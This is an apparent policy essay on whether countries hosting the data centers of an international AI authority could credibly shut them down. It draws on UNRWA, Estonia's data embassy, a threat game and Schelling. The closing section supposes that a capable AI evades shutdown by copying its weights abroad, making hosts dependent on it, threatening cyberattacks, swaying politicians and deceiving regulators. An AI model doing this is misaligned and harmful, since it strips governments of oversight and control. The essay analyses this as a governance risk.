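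Israel's dispute with UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, shows that legal immunity can do little against a government that controls the territory. Israel's parliament banned the agency from operating in the country in October 2024. In December 2025 it also banned supplying electricity and water to the agency's facilities, and the authorities seized its offices in East Jerusalem, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The UN secretary-general threatened to take Israel to the International Court of Justice. After Israeli officials entered an UNRWA health center in January and ordered it to close temporarily, the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2026) said such measures violated the inviolability of UN premises.

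The protests did not reverse the seizures. In May, the secretary-general condemned an Israeli decision to put military facilities in the seized compound, according to UN Geneva (2026). In August, Israel also took over a training center. The acting UN envoy, Alakbarov, called the center "inviolable and immune from any form of interference" in *Statement by the United Nations Special Coordinator*. Israel accuses UNRWA of giving cover to Hamas and says some of the agency's staff took part in the 7 October 2023 attack. Investigators found some problems with the agency's neutrality but said Israel had not provided conclusive evidence for its main allegation, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

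Israel is an unusual host state because the UN considers East Jerusalem occupied territory and Israel does not. UNRWA also has no army and no chips to withhold. A host that closed an AI authority's site might face a much stronger response than Israel did, particularly if the US wanted the site open.

### Data embassies

Some governments are trying to minimize the host's power over a data center by setting up data embassies, facilities where one state keeps its data and computer systems on another's territory but under its own control. Estonia signed an agreement for one in Luxembourg in June 2017, and Monaco's opened there in July 2021, according to Luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

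The Estonian site has many of an embassy's protections under its agreement with Luxembourg, though it is not legally an embassy. The agreement, attached to the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017), bars Luxembourg's police and soldiers from entering without Estonia's approval, which is presumed in a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it would protect itself, and may not search or seize the data. Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, but even then Luxembourg may hand the equipment only to a representative of Estonia.

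The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a framework to extend this idea to AI computing. It recommends encryption that leaves no keys with intermediaries, a log of every access request from the host, and "exit portability", meaning the guest can move its data and work elsewhere. Operators should rehearse such moves. The legal basis could be a treaty like Estonia's or a law passed by the host. Bahrain already lets foreign law apply to designated cloud facilities, and Saudi Arabia has drafted a similar law for AI.

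An AI authority whose members wanted a physical veto could adopt only part of this framework. It could use encryption, which makes it harder for a host to take over a data center but doesn't stop the host from shutting it down. Exit portability would weaken the veto, because a host has little leverage over an authority that can move its work abroad within hours.

Even the full framework would not physically prevent a host from cutting a cable. Luxembourg could cut off the Estonian government records it hosts, and Estonia's formal remedy would be arbitration. Luxembourg has little reason to do this, since the records don't threaten it. An authority building the world's most powerful AI could not assume that its hosts would feel as safe.

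### What the host would lose

A host that closed a site would lose tax revenue, jobs, and any services that depended on the site. It might also lose the benefits of membership, which in Forethought's draft treaty include votes, a share of the profits, and the right to buy frontier chips. The draft bars all AI-related trade with countries that are not "in good standing." But it defines good standing only for non-members and has no rule about a member that closes a site, so a host would have to guess how the other members would respond.

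The draft would also make it much easier to punish a small host than the US. Enforcing the agreement counts as a major decision, so the US has enough votes to block any penalty against itself. Other members could still impose sanctions under their own laws, but those would be expensive against a country that designs most of the chips.

### When the threat is believable

A simple game shows how these costs affect the host's decision:

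1. The host demands that the authority stop or change an operation, and threatens to close its site.
2. The authority gives in or carries on.
3. If it carries on, the host either closes the site or backs down.

The authority has to work out the last step first. Let H be the harm the host expects if the operation goes ahead, p the chance that closing the site would prevent that harm, and C what closing would cost the host. The host gains by closing if

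p × H > C

If the authority knows that the inequality holds, it should believe the host's threat and give in if doing so would harm it less than a shutdown. If it knows that the inequality fails, it can refuse, because the host would not carry out the threat.

The numbers below are invented and in arbitrary points. In this example, the host loses 5 points if it shuts the data center down temporarily and 40 if it destroys the chips.

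| Case | Harm expected (H) | Chance a shutdown prevents it | Host's net gain from a shutdown | Chance destruction prevents it | Host's net gain from destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 20 | 80% | +11 | 80% | −24 |
| Dispute over money | 2 | 50% | −4 | 0% | −40 |
| Strongest member seizes the authority and needs this site | 100 | 10% | +5 | 60% | +20 |
| Strongest member seizes the authority and does not need this site | 100 | 0% | −5 | 0% | −40 |

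#### A false alarm

Suppose the host sees signs of a forbidden training run. It thinks there is a one in five chance that the run is real, and a real run would do 100 points of harm, so the expected harm is 20 points. A temporary shutdown makes sense if it would do less harm than that, even though four out of five such shutdowns would be in response to runs that weren't real, if the host's estimate is accurate.

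The authority should believe this threat, and it can easily give in by letting the host's inspectors examine the run. But if the inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the authority may have to choose between a pause and a shutdown every time a host becomes suspicious.

#### A dispute over money

A host that closed its site to get 2 points more in fees would lose 5 points, with perhaps an even chance that the authority would then agree to pay. Destroying the chips would make no sense, because the host would earn no fees from a ruined data center.

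Kyrgyzstan's threat to close the Manas air base was easier to believe because Russia had just promised its government loans and aid. In the game, a rival of the authority might offer the host 6 points to close the site, which would turn the host's loss of 4 into a gain of 2.

The authority might also pay because it didn't know whether the host would carry out its threat. If a shutdown would cost the authority $1 billion and the host wanted $50 million, paying would be cheaper whenever the chance of a shutdown was above 5%. That calculation leaves out the other hosts, who would see that the threat had worked and might make their own.

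#### A real seizure

If the strongest member tried to seize the authority, the stakes would be high enough for the host to consider almost any response. But a temporary shutdown may not work, since the strongest member could send troops to reopen the site, and the table puts its chance of success at 10%. Destroying the chips is more likely to work because retaking the site would not restore them.

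Even a believable threat might not deter the seizure. Suppose success is worth 100 points to the strongest member, and it expects the host to destroy the chips on its territory, which would leave a 40% chance of success. If failure did the member no harm, the attempt would be worth 40 points on average, and the member would go ahead. It would be deterred only if failure meant losing more than about 67 points, because a 60% chance of that loss would outweigh the 40 points. The threat of destruction would therefore need to be combined with something worse, such as sanctions by all the other members or the risk of war.

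If the strongest member does not need the site, as when the American half of the compute in Forethought's plan is enough on its own, withholding the site gives the host no leverage. Several hosts acting together might withhold enough compute to matter, but each would be tempted to let the others act and bear the consequences.

### Switching off or destroying

Thomas Schelling, the economist who suggested basing an international force inside the big industrial countries, analyzed threats that would also hurt the country carrying them out. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he argued that this harm need not matter much if the other side believes the threat, just as people can stop trucks by walking in front of them. The difficulty is convincing the other side, which will expect a sensible government to reconsider at the last moment.

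That difficulty is much greater for destruction than for a temporary shutdown. A cabinet that threatened to destroy several billion dollars' worth of chips over a disputed safety test would seem to be bluffing. Schelling's example of a threat that is too drastic is a tank facing rioters, who may doubt that the crew would run them over. "A mildly electric bumper" would protect the tank better, because the crew need not hesitate to use it. Turning off a data center for three days is a similarly mild threat. The host can also repeat or extend the shutdown, and learn each time from how the authority reacts.

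Finnveden's variant, in which each founder could destroy its own GPUs, is therefore best suited to the extreme case it was meant for. However, a host that expects foreign troops to take its site has to destroy the chips before the troops arrive, perhaps while it is still unsure whether a seizure is really coming. A temporary shutdown would be less effective against a seizure but would do far less harm if the host turned out to be wrong.

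Schelling's remedy for a threat that others doubt is to give up the choice of whether to carry it out, as an army gives up the choice to retreat when it burns the bridge behind it. The other side then has the last chance to avoid a clash. A host could do this by passing a law that disconnected the data center unless a regulator certified every month that inspectors had been given full access. The authority could avoid a shutdown by letting inspectors in, and the government would not need the courage to order one. But a lost form or a strike by the regulator's staff could then turn off a model that hospitals relied on, and it would be reckless to use such a rule to trigger the data center's destruction.

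### A written right to suspend a site

A treaty could make a temporary shutdown lawful. For example, it could let each host suspend a site for up to 14 days if the host gave its reasons and admitted inspectors from the other members. The site would then restart unless the members voted to extend the suspension. None of the agreements with CERN, the IAEA or Estonia gives the host such a right. The Swiss security clause comes closest because it lets the government act first and consult as soon as it can.

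The best argument for a written right is that it would make the veto usable in moderate cases, where it does the most good. A host that lawfully suspended operations would not lose its membership or face sanctions. If its loss from a shutdown fell from 5 points to 2, and the shutdown still had an 80% chance of working, the host would act when it expected 2.5 points of harm instead of 6.25. For a danger that would do 100 points of harm, that means acting at a probability of 2.5% instead of 6.25%. Other members would also understand why police had arrived at the data center. Without a written right, they might mistake a safety shutdown for the start of a takeover and respond with force.

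The same numbers are also the best argument against it. A host that acts on a suspicion with only a 2.5% chance of being true will usually be wrong. It could also invent a suspicion to win a concession, and inspectors might struggle to prove bad faith. If a training run needed all nine hosts and they used their 14 days one after another, the run would lose 126 days. A rival could also cause a delay by feeding false evidence to the most nervous government.

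A host's right to suspend a data center would be almost useless against the worst cases if it had to give advance notice, because an authority that learned of a suspension an hour beforehand could copy the weights abroad. The host would need to give notice at the moment it acted, which would also make abuse of the right hard to prevent.

A narrow right to suspend operations still looks better than none. The treaty could limit each host to one suspension a year without the others' consent, and make it pay for the lost time if it refused inspectors or could not show any reasonable grounds. A host would then pay little for an honest mistake, but would still have good reason not to close a site over a fee dispute. The right would not restrain a member that was already seizing the authority, and a host facing such a seizure would probably ignore the treaty's limits on suspension.

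### An authority that could act first

The game so far assumes that the authority waits for the host to move, but an authority with very capable AI might act first. Nobody has tested what such an AI could do to a government, so any answer is speculative, though the game shows what the AI would have to change.

It could reduce p, the chance that a shutdown works. It might predict a shutdown a day ahead by analyzing officials' statements, police movements or intercepted messages, and move the weights and the work to another country. It could also raise C by making the host depend on it. A government whose tax system, power grid and hospitals all ran on the authority's models would be much more reluctant to close a data center, even if nobody had threatened it.

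The authority could also threaten the host with cyberattacks, or influence its politicians and voters until they no longer wanted to use the veto. In Forethought's draft, the project promises not to use AI to violate any country's national sovereignty. But this promise is a benefit for countries in good standing, so a host that had lost that status might lose the protection when it needed it. A government that controlled the authority could also ignore the promise.

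Even a manual shutdown needs someone to order it, and the authority may find it easier to prevent the order than to defend the building. This gives hosts a reason to act early, before the AI is capable enough to stop them, although they will then have less evidence that it is dangerous. A monthly disconnection law would help somewhat, because the authority would have to obtain a certificate every month rather than just delay a decision. It might still obtain one by deceiving the regulator.
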